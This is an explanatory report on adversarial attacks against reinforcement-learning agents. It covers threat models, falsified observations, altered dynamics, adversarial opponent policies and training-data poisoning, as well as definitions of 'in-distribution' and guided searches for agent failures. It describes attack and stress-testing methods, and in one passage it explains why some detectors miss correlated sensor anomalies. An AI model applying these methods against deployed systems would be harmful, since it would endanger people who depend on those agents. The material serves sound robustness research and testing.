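# Adversarial examples in reinforcement learning: environments inside and outside the training distribution

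## What is an adversarial example when the learner is an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Researchers call the program an agent and its surroundings the environment. After each action the agent receives a number that measures how well that step went, but nobody tells it which action would have been right. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) lists games, robotics, driving and energy management among the uses of reinforcement learning.

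An agent that did well throughout training can still fail badly in an environment that someone has chosen or altered to make it fail. Such an environment is the agent's counterpart to an adversarial example, an idea that comes from image recognition. The idea changes somewhat when applied to agents, because an agent's mistakes affect the situations it faces later.

### States, actions and returns

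Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is learning to clean a flat. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, its battery charge, and the locations of the furniture and dirt. The robot has no access to most of this and receives only an observation, such as the readings of a bump sensor and a small camera. It uses the observation to choose an action, such as driving forward or turning left, and the world moves to a new state. The robot then receives a reward, perhaps one point for each gram of dirt it collects and minus fifty for falling down the stairs.

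An episode is one run from start to finish. The robot's episode begins when it leaves its dock and ends when it returns or its battery runs out. A trajectory is the record of states and actions during an episode, and the return is the sum of the episode's rewards. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network to increase the expected return.

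The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for testing trained policies, writes it as (S, A, R, P). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. R gives the reward for each step, based on the state, the action and the next state. P is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

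When the agent receives only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. Schott and colleagues add two items for this case, a set X of possible observations and an observation function O(x|s), the probability of receiving observation x in state s. Two corners of the flat may look the same to the camera, so that a single observation stands for two different states. The return of a trajectory τ is then

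R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards of successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

Both lists omit how an episode begins, which matters a good deal here. Simulators usually offer a "reset" function, which starts a new episode, and a "step" function, which carries out one action. The environment configuration is whatever the reset fixes (the floor plan, the location of the dock, the starting charge). Gimitest wraps both functions, so a tester can set up an awkward starting state at the reset or falsify the sensor readings at any step.

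### From altered pictures to any input meant to cause a mistake

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that a good image classifier labelled correctly and calculated slight changes to the pixels that made it label them wrongly. The altered pictures typically looked the same as the originals to a person, according to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence after a faint pattern of calculated noise is added.

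This gives the narrow definition, and *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) has a formal version of it. Let h be the classifier and x a picture with the correct label y. A second picture x′ is an adversarial example of x if

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, h(x) = y and h(x′) ≠ y.

The double bars denote the distance between the two pictures, for instance the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the largest distance the attacker is allowed. An attacker who can inspect the network finds x′ by computing which direction of change in each pixel increases the network's error, then shifting the pixels that way.

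According to Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, experimenters keep the change small so that they know the correct label, rather than for stealth. Nobody has labelled the altered picture, but if it is close enough to a labelled one, the old label still holds, and the experimenter can score the classifier without paying a person to look. Goodfellow would prefer to test classifiers on every possible input if there were some way of labelling them all.

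Goodfellow favours a wider definition than the one in Szegedy's paper, although he says he coined the term while helping to write that paper. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the wider definition, which covers any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. Goodfellow's example is a photograph he took on his phone of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He altered no pixels but deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. On this definition an input counts even when the attack fails, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that if the change had to be imperceptible, no picture could count as an adversarial example for a person, because a change in the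 person's answer is a change in what the person perceives.

Both definitions are still in use, and research communities differ in which one they usually mean. Machine-learning papers tend towards the narrow one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the panda and a small distance between two inputs, and *Get Global Guarantees* describes its formal definition as often the most widely accepted. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, often mean the wide one. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to catch story continuations in which a character gets hurt, then hired contractors to write injurious sentences that it would pass as safe, letting them write whatever they liked. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning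 Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts rotated images and deliberately selected real photographs as attacks alongside pixel noise.

The wide definition is more useful for agents because a definition based on small changes requires an original to change, and an awkward floor plan is not a slightly altered version of some correct one.

### Mistakes that carry forward

An agent's mistake can affect the situations it faces next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one picture has no effect on the next picture. Suppose false readings cause the robot to make a wrong move at one step in a hundred. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one wrong move in a 200-step episode would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But the steps are not independent, because one wrong turn may take the robot into a part of the flat where it handles everything worse. *Reward-Preserving Attacks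 For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this compounding along the trajectory as the recurring difference from supervised learning, in which every training input comes with its correct answer.

How an attack's effects compound depends on the type of attack. Schott and colleagues note that a false observation leaves the true state of the world alone, so it affects the rest of the episode only if it changes what the agent does. A change to the dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next, directly alters the next state and therefore the rest of the trajectory. For example, a gust of wind moves a drone whatever its policy does, while a false wind reading has no effect if the policy ignores it.

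An agent's inputs depend on its earlier actions, whereas a classifier's answers have no influence on which test picture comes next. A robot that always keeps to the left wall will have seen little of the right side of the room. An adversary who pushes it there once changes every later observation without tampering with any of them. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that altered dynamics or observations can lead an agent to states it never met in training, even when the adversary has added no new states to the environment.

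The hardest difference to deal with is that an agent's actions have no correct labels. A classifier that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong because the image is labeled "panda". An agent has only the return, and a low return does not show which action was wrong, or whether any was. Gross and colleagues use a simulated spaceship that has to land on a planet. One of their test cases starts it at high altitude with a limited supply of fuel and checks whether it lands without crashing or running out. If there is too little fuel, every possible policy crashes, so a crash is not evidence against the policy being tested. A failure in a chosen environment therefore counts as a mistake only if a good policy could have done better there. The same problem arises when attacks are used in training. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks*, overly aggressive attacks can make the task effectively unsolvable,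 which leaves the agent nothing to learn from.

Software testers have a partial solution to this problem. They call any procedure that decides whether an outcome is correct an oracle, and when they have no oracle, they can check how two runs relate. Gross and colleagues suggest raising the gravity in the landing task and checking that the ship uses more thrust. If it does not, the agent has a fault. This relation is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it, so an agent that passes the check may still have faults.

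### Where an adversary can act

Security researchers describe an attacker by a threat model, a statement of what the adversary may change, by how much, and what it knows. Gilmer and colleagues want every paper to state all of this, along with the attacker's goal and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. The order matters because a defender who moves second can collect the attacks and train on them, whereas an attacker who moves second has time to search for whatever the finished model does badly.

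Attacks on trained agents usually take this second form. The agent under attack is called the victim, and experimenters usually hold its policy fixed while the adversary tries one thing after another. Adam Gleave, who attacked simulated robots this way as a graduate student at Berkeley, told Daniel Filan in an interview that he had some sympathy for the victim. If an opponent could wipe his memory and replay the same chess match again and again, he said, they would probably find a move to which he reliably responds with something stupid. A failure under these conditions shows that the agent has a weak point, but not how often the agent would encounter it without an adversary.

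An adversary can act in six places.

- At the starting configuration, the adversary settles the world before the first step, for example by picking the altitude and fuel level from which the spaceship has to land.
- Through the observations, it falsifies what the agent receives and leaves the world as it is, which *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks among the most studied attacks and which *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) carried over from image classifiers to game-playing agents.
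- Through the actions, it changes the command on its way from the policy to the motors, so that the robot turns right after choosing left.
- Through the dynamics, it changes friction, mass, gravity or wind, either once per episode or afresh at each step.
- Through other agents, it controls a second player in the same environment and affects the victim only by moves that the rules allow, in which case researchers speak of an adversarial policy.
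- In the training data, it corrupts the experience from which the agent learns, so that the finished policy already contains the fault.

The last of these, tampering with the training data, differs somewhat from the others. Goodfellow calls it poisoning and reserves the term "adversarial example" for inputs supplied after training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, also sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. This report keeps poisoning separate for a further reason, which is that it changes what the agent trained on and therefore which environments count as familiar.

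The other boundaries are less firm. Mathematically, tampering with an action changes the transition function, since the chosen action no longer has its usual effect, and Schott and colleagues classify it that way. To the victim, an opponent with a fixed policy is also part of the dynamics. In practice, these attacks differ in how much power they assume the adversary has. Gleave objected to sensor attacks on the grounds that an adversary cannot normally add arbitrary noise to a robot's sensors, and that one who could would have much easier ways of breaking the robot. Assuming too powerful an adversary also leads to a poor defence. Schott and colleagues observe that a policy that has to do equally well in every conceivable environment ends up choosing all its actions with equal probability.

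A threat model can strictly limit an attacker's power without specifying how the resulting environment relates to the training distribution. Ordinary machine learning assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Goodfellow distinguishes two ways an attacker can break this assumption. The attacker can send unusual inputs from a different distribution, such as a doctored stop sign, or find one ordinary input that the model gets wrong and send it every time. Ziegler and colleagues similarly divide failures in deployment into those that arise on data unlike the training data and those that occur without any distribution shift, on cases so rare that training never revealed the failure.

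Attacks on agents can also be divided into those that stay inside the training distribution and those that leave it. If the vacuum cleaner was trained in randomly furnished flats, an adversary may pick a flat in which the chair legs happen to form a trap. Random furnishing could have produced that flat during training. An adversary may also overlay calculated noise on the camera image, which no arrangement of furniture would produce. Many attacks are harder to classify. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) allows its attacker only static changes to the environment that are reachable in the original one, but a state can be reachable in principle and still practically never occur in training. Some of these changes therefore yield environments that training could have produced, while others do not. This leaves open where the line between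 them runs and what we can learn about the agent from a failure on either side.

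## What can "inside the training distribution" mean for an environment?

Whether training could have produced an environment depends on what one compares with training, such as the floor plan, the sensor readings or the whole episode. It also depends on how unlikely something must be to count as impossible.

One example can illustrate all the candidate definitions. A warehouse robot carries parcels from a loading dock along the west wall to a packing station along the east wall. The floor between them is a grid of 20 × 20 cells, each one metre wide. Before every training episode, a random generator puts an obstacle in each cell with probability 0.1, independently of the other cells, and discards the rare layouts that leave no route across. The robot has a laser that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions, up to five metres. Each measurement has a Gaussian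 error with a standard deviation of 2 cm.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) models such a family of environments as a contextual Markov decision process. The simulator draws a context c from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode and holds it fixed until the end. The context can affect the rewards, dynamics, observations and starting state, but not the set of actions. For the robot, c is the layout, so "context" is another name for the environment configuration. A simulator could fix chance events within an episode with a random seed, but the survey leaves them out of the context because nobody controls them in the real world. The laser's errors are therefore not part of c.

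### Four definitions for one robot

The configuration definition concerns only the layout. A layout c is in-distribution if it lies in the generator's support:

p(c) > 0.

A floor of 30 × 30 cells is outside the support of the training distribution because the generator never makes one. The support does include every 20 × 20 layout with a route across, even the odd-looking ones. When contexts are numbers, such as the weight of a parcel or the friction of the floor, researchers sometimes use the range of the training values instead. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term interpolation when all the test contexts fall within the limits of the training contexts, and extrapolation when they all fall outside. A test can also combine the two, for example with a parcel weight within the training limits and a floor friction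 outside them. A context can be within the limits but outside the support, as a 5 kg parcel would be if the robot trained only with parcels of 1–2 kg and 9–10 kg.

The observation definition compares what the robot's sensors deliver with what they delivered in training. An episode is in-distribution if

p_obs(oₜ) ≥ λ at every step t,

where oₜ is the observation at step t, p_obs is the density of all training observations pooled together, and λ is a cut-off that the tester chooses. The 30 × 30 floor passes if its obstacles are as thinly spread as in training, since the laser reaches only five metres and the surroundings look the same. The weakness of this definition is that it does not check whether an observation fits the robot's actual position. An adversary could replay readings from an empty aisle while the robot drives at a stack of pallets, and every reading would count as familiar.

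The state definition concerns the situations that the trained policy gets into. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a state s on-policy if

Pr(π visits s, from a training start) > α,

where π is the trained policy and α is a small positive number. A state is reachable if some policy, not necessarily the trained one, visits it with probability above α. Off-policy states are reachable but not on-policy, and all remaining legal states are unreachable. Suppose a forklift shoves the robot into a dead-end alcove that its finished policy always avoids. The layout is ordinary. The readings are familiar too, because the robot blundered into alcoves early in training, when it acted more randomly. But the state is off-policy. Witty and colleagues point out that an evaluator without access to the training episodes cannot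 tell whether the agent met a given off-policy state while learning. Only unreachable states are certain to be new.

They tested such states in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player scores by covering the segments of a track while avoiding five enemies. Every training game began from the same position. When the experimenters marked one segment as covered before the first move, a state no training game could have produced, the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, although the board was closer to completion than usual. They also tried covering between one and four segments at random or moving the player's start. The agent mostly stood still and often ended the episode without covering any segments. Agents trained on boards with randomly covered segments earned 77 percent of the baseline agent's reward, and agents trained with moved starts earned 90 percent, so the altered boards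 were playable.

The Amidar result also matters for the observation definition, because a board with one extra covered segment looks almost normal to a person. Witty and colleagues compared boards by the activations in the last layer of the agent's network and found that the boards where the agent did worst were far from any seen in training. Whether an observation resembles the training observations therefore depends on how we measure similarity.

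*Explore-Go* (2024) applies reachability to whole test tasks. It calls generalisation "unreachable" if the states that the best policy would visit in the test cannot be reached in training. A cut-off such as α can work in Amidar because the game is deterministic and starts from one position, so individual states can have a high probability. The warehouse robot's full state includes the layout, and any particular layout is so improbable that no state would exceed a sensible α. The state definition therefore works for the robot only with a coarser description of the state, such as the robot's position relative to the obstacles within five metres.

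The trajectory definition is the strictest. A trajectory τ in training has the probability

p(τ) = p(c) · p(s₀|c) · ∏ₜ O(oₜ|sₜ) · π(aₜ|oₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ, c),

which multiplies the chances of the layout, the starting state and then, for every step, the observation, the action and the next state. A test is in-distribution if its trajectories follow this same distribution. Suppose dust on the laser makes every measurement slightly too long. An error of 2 cm is ordinary, but the chance of thirty errors in a row with the same sign as the dust produces is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion.

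*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) tested whether existing detectors catch a change of this kind. In the paper's simplest environment, the state is constant and the agent observes random noise. At some point in the episode, the noise becomes correlated from one step to the next, while its magnitude stays the same. A leading detector, which predicts the next state and flags an anomaly when the prediction is far off, scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A detector that computes statistics over windows of ten steps scored 0.89. The anomaly was detectable over ten-step windows but hardly at all from one step to the next.

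The following table compares the four definitions on three of these cases, using the coarser description of the robot's state and assuming that the dust barely changes the robot's route.

| Case | Configuration | Observations | States | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 30 × 30 floor with ordinary spacing | out | in | in | out |
| A forklift shoves the robot into an alcove it avoids | in | in | out | out |
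| Every laser error has the same sign | in | in | in | out |

Taken literally, the trajectory definition puts every adversarial environment outside the training distribution. Someone who picks layouts because the robot does badly in them changes how often each layout comes up, even if every layout is ordinary. The definition is usable only if it tolerates some difference from the training distribution. The configuration definition needs to be stricter, because it counts too many environments as inside.

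### Possible, but practically never

A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so every laser reading is in the support. This includes a reading that is 30 cm off, which lies fifteen standard deviations from the true distance, where the density is about 10⁻⁴⁹ of its peak value. Requiring an adversary to stay within the support therefore doesn't limit how it can falsify the laser readings.

Layouts raise the same problem. The generator places 40 obstacles on average, with a standard deviation of 6. A maze with 200 obstacles and one winding route is in the generator's support. But it lies about 27 standard deviations above the average, so in practice the generator would never produce it.

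A density threshold, which admits a layout only if p(c) ≥ λ, does not fix this, because a threshold low enough to admit ordinary layouts also admits the empty floor. The empty floor has probability 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, while a particular layout with 40 obstacles has probability 0.1⁴⁰ × 0.9³⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁷. The empty floor is therefore about 10³⁸ times likelier than any one ordinary layout, yet the generator practically never produces it, because there are so many more layouts with about 40 obstacles.

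Some detectors apply a density threshold indirectly. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an earlier finding that a neural network's uncertainty from lack of data is roughly proportional to 1/p(x), where p(x) is the density of the training data at the input x. They estimate this uncertainty, for example from the disagreement among ten output heads of one network, and flag an input if its uncertainty is more than one standard deviation above the average for the training data. If the uncertainties were normally distributed, this rule would flag about 16 percent of the training data.

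The typical set deals with the empty floor. It contains the outcomes whose probability is close to what the generator usually yields. For a layout of n = 400 cells, the condition is

| −(1/n) log₂ p(c) − H | ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy per cell, the average of −log₂ of the probability of what the generator puts there. For a 10 percent chance of an obstacle, H is about 0.47 bits. With ε = 0.1, the typical set consists of the layouts with 28 to 52 obstacles, which make up roughly 96 percent of what the generator produces. The empty floor has 0.15 bits per cell and the maze about 1.74, so both are out.

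Even a very strange layout can belong to the typical set. For example, a layout with 40 obstacles might have nineteen in a north–south column with one gap, and the rest scattered. It has the same probability as any other layout with 40 obstacles, so no rule based on p(c) alone can tell it apart. Yet fewer than one random layout in 10¹⁶ contains such a wall. To call the layout out-of-distribution, we have to name the feature that makes it unusual, preferably before seeing where the robot fails. Every layout is unusual in some respect, so if we choose the feature afterwards, we can make almost any failure look like a rare event.

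Two further criteria apply to the adversary rather than to a single layout. Let q(c) be the probability that the adversary presents layout c. A divergence bound limits the overall difference between q and p, for example by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(c) log (q(c)/p(c)) ≤ ρ.

A density-ratio bound limits the difference at every layout separately:

q(c)/p(c) ≤ k for all c.

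*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an adversary that respects a density-ratio bound. To find failures of a trained driving agent, the adversary draws 1,000 race tracks from a generator, uses earlier data to predict how likely the agent is to crash on each, and runs the agent on the track with the highest predicted risk. For a simulated humanoid, it draws 10,000 starting poses. The adversary can pick a track only if it is among the 1,000 drawn, so it is at most 1,000 times as likely as the generator to produce any given track. The inverse of this ratio makes it possible to estimate the ordinary failure probability from an adversarial search.

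The two bounds can rank adversaries in opposite orders. An adversary that uses the generator 99 percent of the time and presents one particular walled layout the other 1 percent has a divergence of only about 1.2 (with natural logarithms), because divergence is an average. An adversary that picks the worst of 1,000 generated layouts has a divergence of about 5.9. The first adversary is therefore closer to training by divergence but much further away by density ratio, since it makes the walled layout more than 10⁵⁴ times likelier than the generator does.

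However, an adversary that always presents the same ordinary layout also has an enormous density ratio, because any single layout is very improbable under the training distribution. The ratio measures how selective the adversary is, not how unusual the layout looks. A long search can find a failure on a typical layout even if the agent rarely fails on such layouts.

An adversary who changes only the configuration has the same density ratio for trajectories as for layouts, because all the other factors in p(τ) cancel. If the adversary interferes at every step, the ratios for each step multiply. Making each step's outcome 5 percent likelier than in training gives a ratio of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, after 200 steps. Much of the theory of robust reinforcement learning limits the adversary step by step. Schott and colleagues describe the common assumption that the adversary can choose a change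 separately for each combination of state and action, from an "uncertainty set" of permitted changes. This assumption makes the worst case computable, but it also lets an adversary stay close to training at each step and still produce trajectories that would almost never have occurred in training.

### Robustness on and off the support of an image distribution

Image classification has a theory of how robustness inside the distribution relates to robustness outside it. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator g makes every natural image by transforming a vector z of d independent Gaussian numbers. For an image x = g(z) and a classifier f, they define two distances:

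r_in(x) = the smallest ‖g(z + r) − x‖ for which f(g(z + r)) ≠ f(x),

r_unc(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ for which f(x + r) ≠ f(x).

The in-distribution robustness r_in is measured using only changes that produce another image the generator can make, while the unconstrained robustness r_unc allows any change to the pixels. The unconstrained adversary has more options, so r_unc ≤ r_in.

Fawzi and colleagues define in-distribution by support alone, so an image counts however low its density. For d = 100, a random z has a length of about 10. A vector of length 50 would almost never be drawn, but the image it produces still counts as in-distribution. The definition also counts every change in the classifier's answer, including correct ones. For example, a perfect classifier changes its answer when a large enough change turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

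Restricting the adversary to the support does not make the classifier safe. Suppose moving z by any distance moves the image at most L times as far. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if there are at least two classes and none covers more than half the images, then for any classifier, at least 80 percent of images have r_in ≤ 2L. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of at least √(d − 1). If d is large and L is small by comparison, small changes that stay on the support can alter the answer.

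They also show that a classifier that is robust on the support can be modified to be robust off it. The modified classifier finds the image nearest to its input that the generator can make, and returns the original classifier's label for that image. Suppose a change r to a natural image x alters the modified classifier's answer. The nearest generated image to x + r is at most ‖r‖ from x + r, since x is itself a generated image at that distance. It is therefore at most 2‖r‖ from x, and the original classifier labels it differently from x. So r_in(x) ≤ 2‖r‖, and the modified classifier's unconstrained robustness at x is at least half of r_in(x).

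This repair is useful when the gap between the two distances is large. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) estimated both for classifiers trained on generated images and found much higher in-distribution robustness in every setting it tested. The repair would do nothing for the warehouse robot if one defined "in" by support. Gaussian errors make every reading possible, so the nearest possible reading is the falsified reading itself. The robot would have to replace it with a sufficiently likely reading, which again requires choosing a threshold.

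### The levels seen, the generator and deployment

"The distribution" can mean the finite set of levels the agent trained on, the generator that made those levels, or the environments the agent will meet in use. Suppose the warehouse robot trains on 200 layouts, drawn once and reused throughout training. A new layout from the same generator has zero probability under the first meaning, because it isn't one of the 200, but is an ordinary sample under the second.

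Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, has this structure. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels and test it on all levels. In the survey's formalism, the training distribution is uniform over the 200 seeds and the test distribution is uniform over all seeds, so the two differ. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) treats the training and test contexts in this kind of problem as disjoint sets sampled from one distribution, so the test levels are new but in-distribution. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses "out-of-distribution" for contexts in the neighbourhood of a single training context, so even a floor with slightly more friction than the one in training is out-of-distribution.

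The choice affects what a failure means. If the robot succeeds on its 200 training layouts but fails on many others from the generator, it has overfitted to those 200, and training on more layouts might help. The survey calls the difference in average return between training and test contexts the generalisation gap, and warns that an agent acting at random has a gap of about zero. If the robot also fails on some of its 200 training layouts, unfamiliarity cannot explain those failures.

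In some experiments, the set of levels the agent saw in training hardly matters. Uesato and colleagues drew the humanoid's starting poses from a pool of about 60 million and trained the agent for roughly 275,000 episodes. The agent had therefore almost certainly never started from a given test pose, but that pose came from the same pool as the training poses.

The same experimenters state that, unlike earlier work on adversarial examples in reinforcement learning, they do not let adversaries generate "inputs outside the distribution on which the agent is trained". This is true of their humanoid agent but not quite true of their driving agent, which they trained on tracks with sharper turns than the original generator's because this cut its failure probability roughly twentyfold. Fewer than 20 of the training tracks could have come from the original generator, yet they tested the agent on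 that generator's tracks. "In-distribution" therefore refers to the original generator for the driving agent, and to the training distribution for the humanoid. The driving agent's failures are still informative, and arguably more damning, because the test tracks were milder than those it trained on.

Deployment is the hardest of the three to specify. Schott and colleagues write the distribution of environments that an agent will face in use as Φ(Ω|π), where Ω is an environment. It may depend on the policy π, since an attacker can study the policy before acting. They add that Φ is unknown during training, which usually takes place in a single environment. The survey describes the move from simulator to reality as a split of the set of contexts into simulated and real ones. Researchers who randomise the simulator's friction, masses and colours hope to widen the training contexts until the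 real ones are close to them.

Warehouse staff stack pallets in rows rather than placing them at random, so the wall with a single gap may be routine in deployment. The generator would produce it less than once in 10¹⁶ layouts, which makes it out-of-distribution for all practical purposes relative to the generator. A robot's failure there would show that the generator was poorly chosen, and a tester who searches only the generator's typical layouts is unlikely to find that failure.

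### The terms used in out-of-distribution detection

Other researchers build detectors that warn when an agent has left its training distribution, so that the agent can stop or call a person. To test a detector, they need a rule for labelling cases as inside or outside the distribution, and this rule does not always match their own definition of those terms.

Sedlmeier and colleagues, who built a detector for out-of-distribution cases in reinforcement learning, define the in-distribution set as the pairs of states and actions used in training. In their experiments, however, they label cases by the configuration that produced them. Their grid world has two rooms, with the agent's start on one side and the goal on the other. The training configuration draws the start from columns 0 to 4 and the goal from columns 7 to 11. The mildest altered configuration shifts both ranges by one column, so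 the start comes from columns 1 to 5 and the goal from columns 6 to 10. Each range shares four of its five columns with the training range. If the draws are uniform, 64 percent of episodes from the altered configuration begin with a start and goal that training could have produced, but they are all labelled out-of-distribution.

The detectors based on several output heads did worst on that mildest configuration, with an F1-score of 0.674 out of 1 (the score combines missed cases and false alarms). They reached 0.958 on the fifth altered configuration, whose starting columns do not overlap with those of training. Part of the difference may come from the labels, because a detector is marked wrong when it correctly recognises a possible training episode as familiar.

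In image classification, researchers distinguish a shift in the inputs from a shift in the labels, such as the arrival of a new class of object. This distinction does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, which has no labels. To clarify the terminology, Nasvytis and colleagues call a change to the observations a sensory anomaly and a change to the dynamics a semantic anomaly. Generalized out-of-distribution detection is the task of detecting either kind.

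These terms classify a change by the part of the environment it affects, which is useful for building detectors, but they do not measure how far the change takes the agent from training. A one percent change in gravity is a semantic anomaly even if the agent trained under gravity that varied by ten percent, unless the reference distribution is defined to include that variation. A hard layout that an adversary picks from the robot's own generator is not an anomaly of either kind. The covered segment in Amidar fits neither term well, because the rules of the game stay the same and the agent sees the board accurately, but no training game could have reached that board.

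Schott and colleagues draw a different boundary. They treat support shifts, which add or remove possible states, actions or observations, as a separate out-of-domain problem, while their survey covers changes to the observation function or the dynamics. Whether a change counts as a support shift depends heavily on how one writes down the model. If the set of possible observations contains every distance from zero to five metres, a falsified laser reading that is 30 cm off is an altered observation and not a support shift, however improbable it would have been in training.

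## Do agents fail inside the distribution they were trained on?

Agents do fail in environments from their training distribution, but a well-trained agent may fail so rarely that ordinary testing finds no failures. Uesato and colleagues trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet from a random standing pose. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median agent of the five they tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran that agent for 10,000 random episodes would have a 91 percent chance of seeing no fall. With 300,000 episodes, more than training took, the chance of seeing no fall would still be about 6.5 percent.

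### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

A tester could speed up the search by training a second network to predict which poses lead to a fall. But that network would need many examples of falls, and the finished agent falls only once per 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues instead took the examples from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. Their search has four steps.

1. During training, record each episode's starting configuration, the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. Discard the earliest episodes, in which the agent fails very often.
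2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure for a given configuration and version of the agent.
3. Draw a pool of new configurations from the generator and pick the one with the highest predicted risk for the finished agent.
4. Run the agent there. If it copes, draw a new pool and try again.

The new pools protect the search against errors in the predictor. If the experimenters always used the pose with the highest predicted risk, they could keep returning to a harmless pose because of one mistaken prediction.

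The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. The search uses only the ranking of the predicted probabilities, so it doesn't matter much if they are too high. But if the finished agent has a weakness that no earlier version had, the records contain no examples of it.

The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a crash in the driving task or a fall in the humanoid task, across five agents per task. The replay method reruns the configurations on which the agent failed during training, starting with the most recent.

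| Task | Guided search | Replay of training failures | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 | not applicable | 1,000 |
| Humanoid | 33 | 10,000 | 110,000 |

For the humanoid, random testing took about 77 hours to find a fall. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The search picks the riskiest of 10,000 humanoid poses, so by the density-ratio bound it can make a fall at most 10,000 times as likely. The guided search made falls about 3,100 times as likely, nearly a third of that limit. The agent must therefore fall far more often than usual from particular poses, since choosing the pose would make no difference if falls were equally likely from all of them. The weaker versions must have had trouble with similar poses.

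These falls also count as mistakes, because a better policy could have avoided them. The experimenters collected the starting poses from runs of a separately trained agent, leaving out the first ten seconds of each run. They also left out every run that ended in a fall, so that agent had stayed upright from each pose.

The driving result is harder to interpret, because hardly any of the driving agent's training tracks could have come from the generator used in the test. The agent had not crashed on any of those few tracks, so the replay method had no crashes to replay. Unfamiliarity with the generator's tracks could therefore explain some of the crashes that the guided search found, but it can't explain the humanoid's failures.

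### Simple mazes that defeat strong agents

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for failures in a task where agents had recently reached human-level average performance. The agent has to find a goal in a procedurally generated 3D maze, which it sees from a first-person view. The researchers optimised the maze's structure to make the agent fail, and found mazes, some surprisingly simple, in which it did not reach the goal. The failures transferred to other agents, even those with significantly different network architectures.

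The mazes are simple, so difficulty can't explain the failures. They may still be unusual for the generator, because one that usually makes intricate mazes may almost never make a bare one, just as the warehouse generator almost never leaves the floor empty. Unlike picking the worst of 10,000 random samples, optimising a maze's structure does not in itself limit how rare the resulting maze can be. The failures transfer between agents, which suggests that the cause is something the agents share, such as the mazes they trained on, rather than something peculiar to one network.

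In many tasks it is less obvious whether a better policy would have succeeded. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, addressed this problem while searching for weaknesses in TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. His method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. It repeatedly alters starting situations and keeps the one it has found for each cell with the highest regret, meaning how much worse TiZero does than the best possible policy would. Since nobody knows that policy, MADRID estimates regret by comparing TiZero with other trained policies, so a situation in which every team would concede a goal scores low. The altered situations may not be ones that TiZero could have met in training, so high regret alone does not show that TiZero fails inside its training distribution.

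### Counting only new failures

Software engineers call this kind of work search-based testing. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier tool, INDAGO, which trains a classifier on only the configurations and final outcomes in an agent's training log. INDAGO then searches for configurations with a high predicted risk, usually by altering recorded failures. DREAMTEST replaces the classifier with a world model, a network that also learns from the individual steps in the log and can predict how an episode will unfold.

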